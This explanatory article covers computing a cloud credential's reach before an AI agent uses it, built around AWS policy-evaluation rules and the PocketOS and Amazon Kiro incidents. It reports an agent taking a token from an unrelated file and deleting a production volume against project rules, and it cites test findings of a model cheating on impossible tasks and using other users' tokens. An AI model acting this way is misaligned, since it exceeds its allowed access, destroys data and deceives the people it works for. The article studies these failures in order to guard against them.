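# Computing what a cloud credential can reach before an AI agent uses it

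## What a credential permits and what it was issued for

Customers of cloud providers control the computing power, storage and databases they rent by sending requests over the internet. Each request carries a credential, which is a key, token or temporary session that lets its holder act as a particular identity. People usually create a credential for one job, such as uploading files or running a nightly backup. The provider checks requests against the identity's permissions, not against that job, and the permissions often cover much more.

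Effective-permissions analysis means working out everything a credential can do from the access rules. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Before an agent uses a credential, an operator can run this analysis to learn how much harm a single action could do.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. Crane says the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic.

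The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the cloud platform that hosted PocketOS. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then sent a single call to the volumeDelete operation. Railway's server deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold production data.

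Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Accounts that end with the three-month-old backup therefore overstate the damage.

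Retellings have introduced other errors. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the correct date. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) wrongly calls the token an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key. This mistake matters more because AWS and Railway limit their credentials in very different ways.

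Crane and Railway disagree about how much authority Railway's tokens carry. Crane created the token to add and remove custom domain names through Railway's command-line tool, and writes that nothing in the creation process warned of its wider powers. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account scope, the widest available, but concedes that the creation process did not make the choice obvious.

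The documentation partly supports each. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do anything the user can do in all of their workspaces, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment (such as staging or production) within one project. So Crane is wrong that tokens had no limit by environment, and a project token for staging could not have reached production. But none of the three restricts the type of operation, and Railway lists no API token that can only manage domains. If the domains in question belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token that could manage them would probably have allowed someone to delete the production volume.

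### A disputed case at Amazon

A milder incident at Amazon involved a similar gap. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, the Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that AWS customers use, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon disputes much of this. In a public reply in February 2026, it called the interruption brief, blamed "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and said that only Cost Explorer, a service for reviewing AWS spending, was affected, in one of 39 regions. The reply does not address the claim about deleting and recreating an environment. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". On AWS, a role is an identity that people and programs take on temporarily.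 Amazon also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

That is a reasonable defence of Kiro, but it is also an admission that the role's actual permissions differed from what its users believed, and that they learned this from an outage. Amazon's way of granting access made such a surprise likely. Employees quoted in the Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

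### Credential, principal, request and policy

The PocketOS token was the simplest kind of credential, a string of characters in a file. Railway accepts such a string from anyone who presents it, so the agent only needed to have it.

The *principal* is the user, role, service or account whose identity a request uses. Here it was the Railway account behind the token. The agent had no identity of its own on the platform, and Abdelwahab explains that Railway's server honoured its call just as it would have honoured a deployment script's.

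A *request* is one call to a cloud service, described by its principal, action, resource, and circumstances such as the source address or the time. In the PocketOS case, the principal was the account, the action was volumeDelete, the resource was a volume whose identifier began 3d2c42fb, and the circumstances were those of a web call from a developer's machine.

A *policy* is a document of allow and deny statements that the provider checks when deciding whether to permit a request. AWS customers write their own policies, which can be as specific as one action on one folder. Railway's API tokens use the three fixed scopes instead. An account token's scope works like a policy with a single statement that allows whatever the account may do.

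### Intended use, direct reach, full reach and blast radius

The function *allow(p, a, r, c)* gives the provider's decision on a request by principal *p* to perform action *a* on resource *r* in circumstances *c*. The direct reach of a credential is the set of all combinations *(a, r, c)* for which the decision is yes, once the provider has applied every relevant policy and any limit on the credential itself.

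| Term | Meaning | For the PocketOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The requests that someone issued the credential to make | Adding and removing custom domains |
| Direct reach, or effective permissions | Every request that the provider would allow the principal to make now, under all policies together | Every API action open to the account in all its workspaces, including volumeDelete |
| Full reach | Direct reach plus everything the holder could gain by using it | In addition, whatever the account's secrets and running services give access to |
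| Blast radius | The resources and effects that one mistake or compromise could touch | The production data, the backups inside the volume, and the rental firms' Saturday |

A person or program can compute a credential's direct reach from how the account is configured. They can compare that reach with the credential's intended use only if the person who had that use in mind wrote it down. Crane knew what the token was for, but Railway's server could not determine it.

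When a credential's direct reach doesn't cover its intended use, the job breaks and someone fixes it the same day. Excess reach doesn't interrupt the job, so no one has a reason to look for it. The PocketOS token did its domain work without trouble, so Crane never learned what else the token could do.

The word "now" in the definition of direct reach also matters. An account token covers every workspace its owner belongs to, so its reach grows when the owner joins another, even though the token hasn't changed.

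A credential's full reach includes any further access it leads to. Railway's public API lets users deploy code, set the variables that a service reads when it runs, and reset database passwords. Developers commonly keep the keys to outside services in such variables. PocketOS took payments through the payment company Stripe. If the account's readable variables had included a Stripe key, a token for managing domain names would have led to the payment system. Crane does not report that they did. But the agent had already taken one step of this kind on 24 April, when being able to read one file on a developer's machine gave it control over a Railway account. If an agent can search a disk, the analysis has to cover every credential on that disk, not just the one it was given.

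Blast radius differs from the other three because it consists of a request's consequences, which can change while the permissions stay the same. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions from the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to API deletions, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026). An account token can still delete the same volumes, but the owner now has two days to undo a deletion.

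The offsite backups show the opposite error. Someone who had looked only at permissions and Railway's published remarks on backups would have predicted a worse outcome than the one that occurred. The backups were outside the blast radius from the start, although more than thirty hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Estimating the damage requires knowing which requests are permitted, what each request does to the data, and where the copies are.

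### Why instructions in the prompt leave the reach unchanged

PocketOS's project rules banned its agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane showed the rules on screen in an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. (ServiceNow sells software for governing agents, and the lesson it draws suits that business.) In the written "confession" that made the story famous, the agent quoted these rules and admitted to breaking them. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation afterwards that has no connection with the cause. There is stronger evidence that the rules were in place and did not stop the deletion.

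An agent's prompt is an input to the language model, not to the provider's decision about whether to allow a request. That decision depends on the principal, action, resource and circumstances. Railway's server never received the project rules. With the same token, the direct reach is the same whether the prompt tells the agent to stay in staging or contains no instructions. Full reach follows from direct reach and the permissions of other identities, so the prompt does not change it or the blast radius. The intended use also stays the same, because Crane settled it when creating the token.

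A prompt can change how likely the agent is to pick a given request from the set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report of the model's test results, describes coding tasks that Anthropic staff designed to be impossible. The model cheated on 50% of them when given minimal instructions, and on 23% when the prompt asked it to report an infeasible task instead of forcing a solution. In a different set of tests, where the model operated a graphical interface, it frequently worked around obstacles without approval even when the system prompt discouraged this, which earlier models had not done.

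Anthropic's staff had also seen behaviour much closer to the PocketOS case. The model was asked to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on the code-hosting site GitHub but had no login. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. Another time, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had published these observations by February 2026, more than two months before the PocketOS agent searched for a token.

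Even if newer models make such mistakes less often, the worst case still matters where agents run often. If an agent misuses a credential in one run out of 10,000, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Better behaviour is worth having because it lowers the expected loss, but an operator cannot tell from a low misuse rate how large the loss will be when a misuse happens. Crane reaches the same view from experience, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

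Safeguards in the agent's own tools have a related weakness. Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default. This is stronger than an instruction in a prompt because a program enforces it, but it doesn't narrow the role's permissions. Railway's dashboard had a recovery window, but the agent called the API directly, which had none.

Crane could have worked out beforehand, from a few facts, the worst that one action with the token could do. The token had account scope, so it permitted every action open to the account. Deleting a volume was one of those actions, it took effect at once through the API, and the backups were inside the volume. On Railway this reasoning takes a few minutes because the rules are so coarse. On AWS, answering the same question needs a procedure, because several kinds of policy can apply to one request and a role may allow its holder to assume other roles.

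## Collecting the policies that apply and deciding a single request

On AWS, an operator can work out a credential's direct reach in three steps: list the credentials the agent's process can use, collect the policies that apply to each one, and apply AWS's decision rules to particular requests. A fictional role called ReportAgent illustrates the steps.

### The ReportAgent role

ReportAgent is the role of an agent that writes sales reports. The agent's job is to read one folder in sales-data, a bucket in S3, AWS's storage service. S3 keeps files (called objects) in named containers called buckets.

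The role belongs to a member account, one of several AWS accounts that a company manages together as an organization. The account has 40 S3 buckets. Six have names starting with backup-, and another, payroll, holds salary records. None of the buckets has versioning enabled, so S3 keeps no earlier copy when someone overwrites or deletes an object.

Four policies determine what the role can do:

- The role's *identity policy* allows listing, reading, writing and deleting objects in every bucket. It also allows deleting any table in DynamoDB, a database service, and updating the code of etl-nightly, a function in Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand.
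- The role's *permissions boundary*, a cap on what its identity policy can grant, allows only S3 and Lambda actions.
- A *service control policy* (SCP), a cap on the principals of member accounts, allows everything except deleting objects in the backup-* buckets.
- The *bucket policy* on payroll denies access to everyone but HR.

No other policy grants the role anything or restricts it, and no bucket uses an encryption key with a policy of its own.

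### Step 1: list every credential the process can use

An agent's process can usually use more credentials than the one its operator had in mind. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials a coding agent typically inherits from its developer's environment: a key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a cloud profile, and a token for publishing software packages.

A list of only the agent's approved tools understates what the agent can reach. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were built into individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the command shell. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, inherited their parent's permissions. The inventory should therefore cover everything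 that the operating-system account running the agent can access.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep service keys unencrypted in environment variables. Any program the agent starts will normally inherit these variables. Linux also exposes a process's initial variables in a file, which can still show a key after the process has removed it from its own variables.

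Agents often load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. Many skill frameworks run on the user's machine. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the scripts can then read configuration files such as .env and .aws/credentials without anyone granting access to a particular key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a product that keeps keys away from agents. It includes a useful checklist for operators searching for credentials: environment variables, the process environment file, 12 well-known credential paths, the folders where containers mount secrets, and the metadata addresses of AWS and Google Cloud.

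Checking twelve paths is a start, but the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. A broader search checks every readable file for strings that resemble keys, but it will still miss tokens without a recognizable format. Such a search may find many credentials. In the 2025 attack on the Nx software package, which Ganesan summarizes, malicious code collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, an average of more than two per machine. The code used AI command-line tools already on those machines to help with the search.

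**The machine's attached role.** A cloud machine or container can have its own role. Any program on it can request temporary credentials for that role from a local metadata address, so a search of the disk may not find them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls authority that an agent picks up from its surroundings in this way "ambient". The probe in the checklist above can fail even when a role is attached, because it tests version 1 of AWS's metadata service and an administrator can set a machine to accept only version 2 requests, which require the program to get a session token first.

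AWS explains that its software libraries check a series of places for credentials and stop at the first valid one. An older Java library checked environment variables first, then Java settings, web identity tokens, the credentials file, the container's role and finally the machine's role. Checking which credential AWS's tools are using is therefore not enough. An operator who deletes a key from the environment may just move the agent on to the next credential, which could be more powerful.

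Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to programs that offer tools. These programs, called MCP servers, usually hold credentials. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens on a user's behalf.

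If the server runs on the agent's machine and keeps its key in a readable configuration file, the agent can use everything the key permits. If the server runs elsewhere and does not expose the key, the agent can use only the operations the server offers, though these can still give it a lot of access. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, a malicious post in a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent's GitHub tool server had a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

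**Tokens delegated by a user.** An agent may also act with a person's login session or a token the person approved. AWS then evaluates the request as if that person had made it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* also includes emailed one-time passwords among the credentials that agents handle, so an agent with access to a mailbox may be able to log in to services it has no key for.

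Calling GetCallerIdentity with each AWS credential returns the credential's account and principal, and the call requires no permissions. For a role, the response includes the session name, which can affect whether a request is allowed. The process's direct reach is the union of what all its credentials can reach. In the example, the inventory contains only one credential, a temporary session of ReportAgent named "nightly".

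### Step 2: collect the policies

Six kinds of policy can affect a request within one account. The operator reads them in different places, and incomplete results show up in different ways.

| Policy | Attached to | How to read it | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | User, group or role | GetAccountAuthorizationDetails | The IsTruncated flag is true, or a policy has a name but no text |
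| Permissions boundary | User or role | The same call | The role has a boundary whose text is absent |
| Resource | Bucket, queue, secret, encryption key and so on | Usually one call per resource, such as GetBucketPolicy | A 403 or 405 error |
| Service control | Organization root, organizational unit or account | ListPoliciesForTarget at each level, then DescribePolicy | A level with no policy, or a NextToken value that isn't null |
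| Resource control | The same places | The same calls | A level without RCPFullAWSAccess |
| Session | One temporary session | The program that created the session | No record of how the session began |

**Identity policies and boundaries.** One call to Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that manages users, roles and their policies, returns a snapshot of the whole account. SecurityAudit, a ready-made AWS policy for auditors, allows this call, according to *Downloading Account IAM Details* in the manual for Cloudsplaining, a tool that scans AWS accounts for risky permissions.

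The sample response in AWS's *GetAccountAuthorizationDetails* shows how a careless script could miss a user's permissions. The user Alice has no policies of her own, but belongs to a group called Admins, which has the policy AdministratorAccess. The response doesn't include the text of that policy, and the IsTruncated flag is true, so the script has to request the next batch. A batch holds 100 items by default, but AWS sometimes returns fewer even when more remain, so a short batch doesn't prove that the collection is complete.

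**Resource policies** take the most work to collect because each service has its own calls for reading them. According to AWS's *GetBucketPolicy*, a caller reading a bucket's policy needs the `GetBucketPolicy` permission and must belong to the account that owns the bucket. S3 returns a 403 error if the caller lacks the permission, and a 405 if the caller has it but belongs to another account. If the bucket has no policy, S3 returns a 404, according to the older AWS reference quoted in *S3 Get Bucket Policy*.

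If payroll's bucket policy denies all S3 actions to everyone but HR, an auditor can't read the policy either, and the request for it returns a 403. No other bucket policy affects the result for ReportAgent, so a script that treats every error as "no policy" would report that ReportAgent can read 40 buckets, one too many. The account's root user, its original all-powerful login, can read the policy even if the policy denies root access.

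In this case the mistake overstates the role's reach, but another unreadable policy might be the only one that grants some access, and leaving it out would understate the reach. To be safe, the operator should assume that an unreadable resource policy might allow anything the organization's policies permit. Service control policies, resource control policies and boundaries never grant access, so leaving one out can only make the computed reach too large.

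**Organization policies.** An organization arranges its accounts in a tree, with a root at the top and organizational units below it. AWS's *list_policies_for_target* returns only policies attached directly to the chosen level, not those an account inherits from above. If the company attached ReportAgent's SCP to an organizational unit, a query for the account alone would miss it, and the analysis would wrongly show that the role can delete backups.

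If there is one organizational unit between the root and the account, the script must query all three levels for both service control policies and resource control policies. AWS sometimes returns an empty page when more results exist, so the script must continue until NextToken is null. The listing doesn't include the policy text, so the script must make another call for each policy to get it.

Two AWS rules help check the result. AWS's *SCP evaluation* requires an allow statement at every level from the root down to the account, so if a level has no SCP, either the collection failed or the account's principals can do nothing. AWS's *RCP evaluation* states that nobody can detach the default policy RCPFullAWSAccess, so it should appear at every level. Each check applies only if the organization has enabled that type of policy.

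AWS accepts the listing call only from the organization's management account or from a member account that is a delegated administrator, so the administrator of an ordinary member account can't use it to collect the SCPs that apply there. An analysis without those SCPs still gives an upper limit on a role's access. For ReportAgent, that limit would include deleting objects in 39 buckets.

The program that creates a temporary session can restrict it by passing a session policy. IAM doesn't list session policies among the role's own policies, so the operator has to get them from that program. If the operator can't get them, the cautious assumption is that there are none.

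### Step 3: apply the decision rules

AWS (2025) documents the order in which its authorization code evaluates a request. Two terms are important. An *explicit deny* is a deny statement that matches the request. An *implicit deny* is the absence of a matching allow. For a request by a role on a resource in the same account, the steps are:

1. If any policy of any kind contains an explicit deny, AWS refuses the request.
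2. The resource control policies must allow it. The default policy always does, so companies restrict access at this step by adding deny statements.
3. The service control policies must allow it.
4. If the resource's own policy allows this particular session by name, AWS grants the request and skips the remaining steps.
5. Otherwise, either the identity policy or the resource policy must allow it.
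6. The permissions boundary, if there is one, must allow it.
7. The session policy, if there is one, must allow it.

In logical notation, the decision for a role session is:

*allow* = ¬*D* ∧ *R* ∧ *S* ∧ [ *N* ∨ ( (*I* ∨ *Q*) ∧ *B* ∧ *T* ) ]

*D* is true if any policy contains an explicit deny. Five variables are true if the corresponding policies contain a matching allow: *R* for resource control, *S* for service control, *I* for identity, *B* for boundary and *T* for session policies. *R*, *S*, *B* and *T* are also true if no policy of that type exists. *Q* is true if the resource policy allows the role, and *N* is true if it allows the session directly.

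The formula needs changing for some resources. Identity policies alone can't permit someone to assume a role or use an encryption key from AWS's key service, because the role's trust policy or the key's own policy must allow it too. Requests between accounts also follow different rules, because both accounts must allow them.

SCPs don't apply to every principal either. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* states that they don't restrict principals in the organization's management account, and that an SCP attached to a bucket owner's account doesn't restrict principals from outside the organization. If ReportAgent and its buckets were in the management account, the SCP's deny on deleting backups would have no effect.

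#### When a resource policy bypasses the boundary

The term *N* in the formula weakens the permissions boundary, which operators may rely on to confine an agent. ReportAgent's boundary contains no statement about Secrets Manager, the AWS service for storing passwords and keys. If a secret's policy allows the role ReportAgent to read it, the boundary still blocks the request. If the policy instead allows the session ReportAgent/nightly, the request succeeds, even though neither the identity policy nor the boundary allows it.

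| What the resource policy's allow statement names | Can an implicit deny in the boundary still block the request? |
|---|---|
| The role | Yes |
| A session of the role | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that the principal is the role | No |
| An IAM user | No |
| A federated user session (a temporary session that a user creates with GetFederationToken) | No |

A session policy behaves the same way as the boundary for the role and for both kinds of session. SCPs and resource control policies still apply in every row because AWS evaluates them earlier.

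The third row could mislead even careful administrators. To deny access to everyone except one role, AWS recommends a deny statement that covers all principals, with a condition on the role's identifier. An allow statement with the condition reversed looks like a grant to the role, but it bypasses the role's boundary.

An explicit deny in the boundary blocks access even when a resource's own policy allows it. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and contains nothing about Secrets Manager. Nikhil's requests to add objects to the bucket fail even if the bucket's policy allows them, but Nikhil can read a secret if the secret's policy allows it. So an operator who wants a boundary to keep an agent away from a service should explicitly deny that service, not just leave it out.

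#### How far the documented rules can be trusted

AWS doesn't publish the code of its authorization engine, but some of its engineers have compared the engine with the documentation. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) turned the documented rules into a program and ran it alongside the real engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies. They found two edge cases that the documentation had missed, and AWS has since corrected the documentation.

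One of these concerned NotPrincipal, an older way of writing "deny everyone except". A deny statement that uses it always denies any role or user that has a permissions boundary, even one it exempts. If payroll's policy used NotPrincipal and the HR role had a boundary, HR would lose access to its own bucket. ReportAgent's result would be the same either way.

Only two gaps are known in about 1,500 cases, and both have been corrected, which is good evidence for the documented rules. The tests covered how AWS combines policies of different types, but they didn't cover every way of writing a single policy.

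### What ReportAgent can do

When the agent reads an object in sales-data, no deny matches, and the SCP, identity policy and boundary all allow the request, so it succeeds. The same request on payroll fails at the first step because the bucket policy explicitly denies it. Deleting an object in a backup bucket also fails at that step because the SCP explicitly denies it. Deleting a DynamoDB table passes the first step, and both the SCP and the identity policy allow it, but the request fails because the boundary does not.

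| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | SCP | Payroll's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and read objects | Allows in 40 buckets | Allows | Allows | Denies in 1 | 39 buckets |
| Write or overwrite objects | Allows in 40 buckets | Allows | Allows | Denies in 1 | 39 buckets |
| Delete objects | Allows in 40 buckets | Allows | Denies in 6 | Denies in 1 | 33 buckets |
| Delete a DynamoDB table | Allows for every table | No allow | Allows | Not relevant | No tables |
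| Update the code of etl-nightly | Allows | Allows | Allows | Not relevant | 1 function |

The job needs to read one folder, but the role can read and overwrite objects in 39 buckets. The role can't delete a table directly, although it may gain further permissions by changing the code of etl-nightly.

ReportAgent can destroy data in 39 buckets. It can delete objects in 33 of them, none of which is a backup bucket. The other six are the backup buckets, and the role can write to all of them. Writing to the name of an existing object replaces that object, and in an unversioned bucket the old contents are lost. An agent that saves an empty file over a backup there destroys it just as deleting it would. Checking only the delete actions would miss this risk to the backups.

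The policies can't reveal this by themselves, because to AWS's authorization rules s3:PutObject and s3:DeleteObject are simply two different actions.

The SCP also protects only buckets whose names match its pattern. If someone creates a bucket called database-backup, ReportAgent can delete its contents. A pattern can also match more buckets than intended. In AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025), a sample policy keeps a user out of every bucket with "log" in its name, which would include a bucket called catalog.

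### Testing requests with the policy simulator

AWS's policy simulator evaluates requests without carrying them out, so an operator can test a deletion safely. The operator chooses a principal, actions and resources. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the tool tests identity policies, SCPs, one permissions boundary at a time, and resource policies that the operator supplies. It reports whether AWS would allow each action and, for an allow or an explicit deny, which policy was responsible.

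The simulator recently moved into the main IAM console. In August 2026, the cloud consultancy Classmethod tested the new version with a policy that allowed only reading an object. The simulator correctly reported that reading was allowed and deleting was denied (*IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*). The simulator now also supports SCPs with conditions and access between accounts, so an older answer on AWS re:Post, the company's help site, is out of date in stating that it can't test either.

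The simulator should get most of ReportAgent's results right, including the protection against deleting backups. It is also useful to administrators of member accounts, because it applies the organization's SCPs without revealing their text. But it would probably report 40 readable buckets, wrongly including payroll. Only the bucket policy denies ReportAgent access to payroll, and AWS's *How to simulate policies* says the tool doesn't support resource policies when the principal is a role. This is a serious limitation for agents, which often run as roles. The simulator would also miss a resource policy that grants access to the session, and so understate the session's reach.

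The simulator also leaves out resource control policies. AWS warns that the simulator's results can differ from live behaviour when a company uses policies on private network connections, or when one role assumes another.

Conditions can also make the simulator's decision misleading. Suppose a policy allows deletion only from the office network. If the user doesn't supply a source address, the simulator returns an implicit deny and lists the missing value. An operator who reads only the decision would think deletion was impossible, even though an agent on the office network could do it. If the condition appears only in an SCP, the simulator doesn't list the missing value, for security reasons.

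### Why individual tests cannot cover every request

The simulator pairs each action with each resource. Checking whether a credential can list, read, write and delete in 40 buckets takes 160 decisions, which a script can run quickly. But they cover only 160 particular requests, and computing the direct reach means considering every object name and every set of circumstances.

An S3 object name can be up to 1,024 bytes long. Counting only names of exactly 20 lower-case letters, each bucket has 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, possible names. Barnett and colleagues report that AWS's authorization engine handles about one billion decisions per second. At that rate, testing a single action on every one of those names in one bucket would take about 630 billion years. Requests can also differ in source address, time and other circumstances, which multiplies the number to test.

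Testing every existing object would be feasible for many accounts, but it would miss objects and buckets created later. Testing a sample can miss exceptions. For example, if the SCP protected every backup except those in a folder called tmp, testing one object per bucket would probably not reveal that exception.

For ReportAgent, testing one object per bucket is enough, because none of its policies distinguishes between objects in the same bucket or depends on the time or source address. The operator knows this from reading the policies, not from the 160 tests. A person can't reliably check hundreds of statements with overlapping patterns and conditions, so an operator with that many needs a program that analyzes the statements themselves.

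## Checking every possible request to one policy with a logic solver

AWS has a program called Zelkova that can check a policy against every possible request. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes it. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula whose variables stand for the parts of a request, then passes the formula to an SMT solver, so it doesn't have to try requests one at a time. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for numbers, bits and text.

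AWS illustrates the idea on its security blog with arithmetic. A solver asked to prove that x + y > x − y returns a counterexample, such as x = 5 and y = −1. With the added assumption that y is positive, it proves the statement for all such numbers at once. In the same way, a solver can prove that a policy allows no request of a certain kind, including requests for objects that don't exist yet.

### Turning a policy into a formula

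A policy on its own allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the formulas for the allow statements, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are those for the deny statements, the formula for the policy is:

*P* = (*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

The order of the statements makes no difference. Each statement lists principals, actions and resources, and may add conditions. It matches a request if the request's principal, action and resource are all on the lists and every condition holds:

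*statement* = (*p* = *p*₁ ∨ *p* = *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*a* = *a*₁ ∨ *a* = *a*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r* = *r*₁ ∨ *r* = *r*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ …

Suppose the sales-data bucket had a policy with one statement, which let ReportAgent read the reports folder from the company's office network. Its formula would be:

*p* = "ReportAgent" ∧ *a* = "s3:GetObject" ∧ (*r* begins with "sales-data/reports/") ∧ (the source address is in the office range)

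The principal and action are simple comparisons. The folder and the address range take more work, because each covers many possible values.

### Wildcards and address ranges

In a policy, an asterisk stands for any number of characters and a question mark for exactly one. The 2018 version of Zelkova turned most patterns with one or two asterisks into tests of how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. It used regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns, when those tests were not enough.

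| Pattern | What the solver checks |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | Begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
| `*240/*Exam` | Contains "240/" and ends with "Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | Begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| `cs???/Exam*` | Matches a regular expression |
| `a*b*c*d` | Matches a regular expression |

The string "abc" needs its own exclusion because it begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" only by using the same b twice. The last pattern needs a regular expression because the simple tests don't check order. The string "acbd" begins with a, contains b and c, and ends with d, but it doesn't match the pattern.

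Zelkova also needs regular expressions when a policy compares the same value twice, once case-sensitively and once case-insensitively. It writes out both cases of each letter, so "up" becomes `[uU][pP]`.

For address ranges, Zelkova works with bits. An IPv4 address has 32 of them, and the range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address that shares its first 24 bits. Zelkova sets the other eight bits to zero and compares the result with the start of the range:

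(*ip* & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100

The hexadecimal numbers 0B, 16 and 21 are 11, 22 and 33 in decimal. For the wider range 11.22.0.0/16, the mask is 0xFFFF0000 and the result must be 0x0B160000. A solver can prove from these two formulas that every address in the narrow range is also in the wide one.

### Conditions on missing keys

A condition compares the value of a *key*, such as the source address or a tag, with values listed in the policy. Some requests lack some keys. For example, a request from the public internet has no source virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a private network that an AWS customer can set up. Zelkova therefore uses two variables for each key, one for its value and one for whether it is present in the request.

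The general formula that Backes and colleagues give for conditions requires the key to be present. This is correct for ordinary comparisons but not for negated ones. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* states that a condition such as StringNotEquals is true when the key is missing. Other operators have their own rules:

| Operator | Formula for a key *k* and a value *v* | If the key is missing |
|---|---|---|
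| StringEquals | *k* is present ∧ *k* = *v* | False |
| StringNotEquals | *k* is absent ∨ *k* ≠ *v* | True |
| StringEqualsIfExists | *k* is absent ∨ *k* = *v* | True |
| ForAllValues:StringEquals | Every value of *k* in the request equals *v* | True |
| ForAnyValue:StringEquals | Some value of *k* in the request equals *v* | False |
| Null, set to false | *k* is present | False |

*Access Control Verification for Everyone* (AWS, 2020) gives an example that depends on the rule for negated conditions. One statement in a bucket policy allows one account to read the objects, and a second denies everyone if the source VPC is not vpc-abc. AWS concludes that no one can reach the bucket from outside vpc-abc.

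A request from the internet has no source VPC, so StringNotEquals is true and the deny applies. A program that required the key to be present would skip the deny and wrongly report that the account could read the bucket from the internet. The same mistake in an allow statement would be more dangerous, because the program would miss access that the policy grants.

### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy is more permissive than another. Backes and colleagues use the example of a university course that stores its exam and answers in a bucket called cs240.

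- Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers.
- Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the bucket, except that students can't read the answers.

As formulas, with *a* = "getObject" in every part:

*X* = (*p* = "students" ∧ *r* = "cs240/Exam.pdf") ∨ (*p* = "tas" ∧ (*r* = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∨ *r* = "cs240/Answer.pdf"))

*Y* = (*r* begins with "cs240/") ∧ ¬(*p* = "students" ∧ *r* = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

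X is no more permissive than Y if *X* implies *Y*, meaning that Y allows every request that X allows. To check this, the solver looks for a request that makes *X* true and *Y* false. X allows only three combinations of principal and file. Y's allow statement matches all three because both files are in cs240, and none of the three is a student reading the answers. So no request makes *X* true and *Y* false, and *X* implies *Y*.

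The reverse implication fails because Y lets a teaching assistant read cs240/ClassRoster.pdf and X does not. Y also lets strangers read the answers, because its deny statement names only students. A student who sent the request without logging in could probably read them too.

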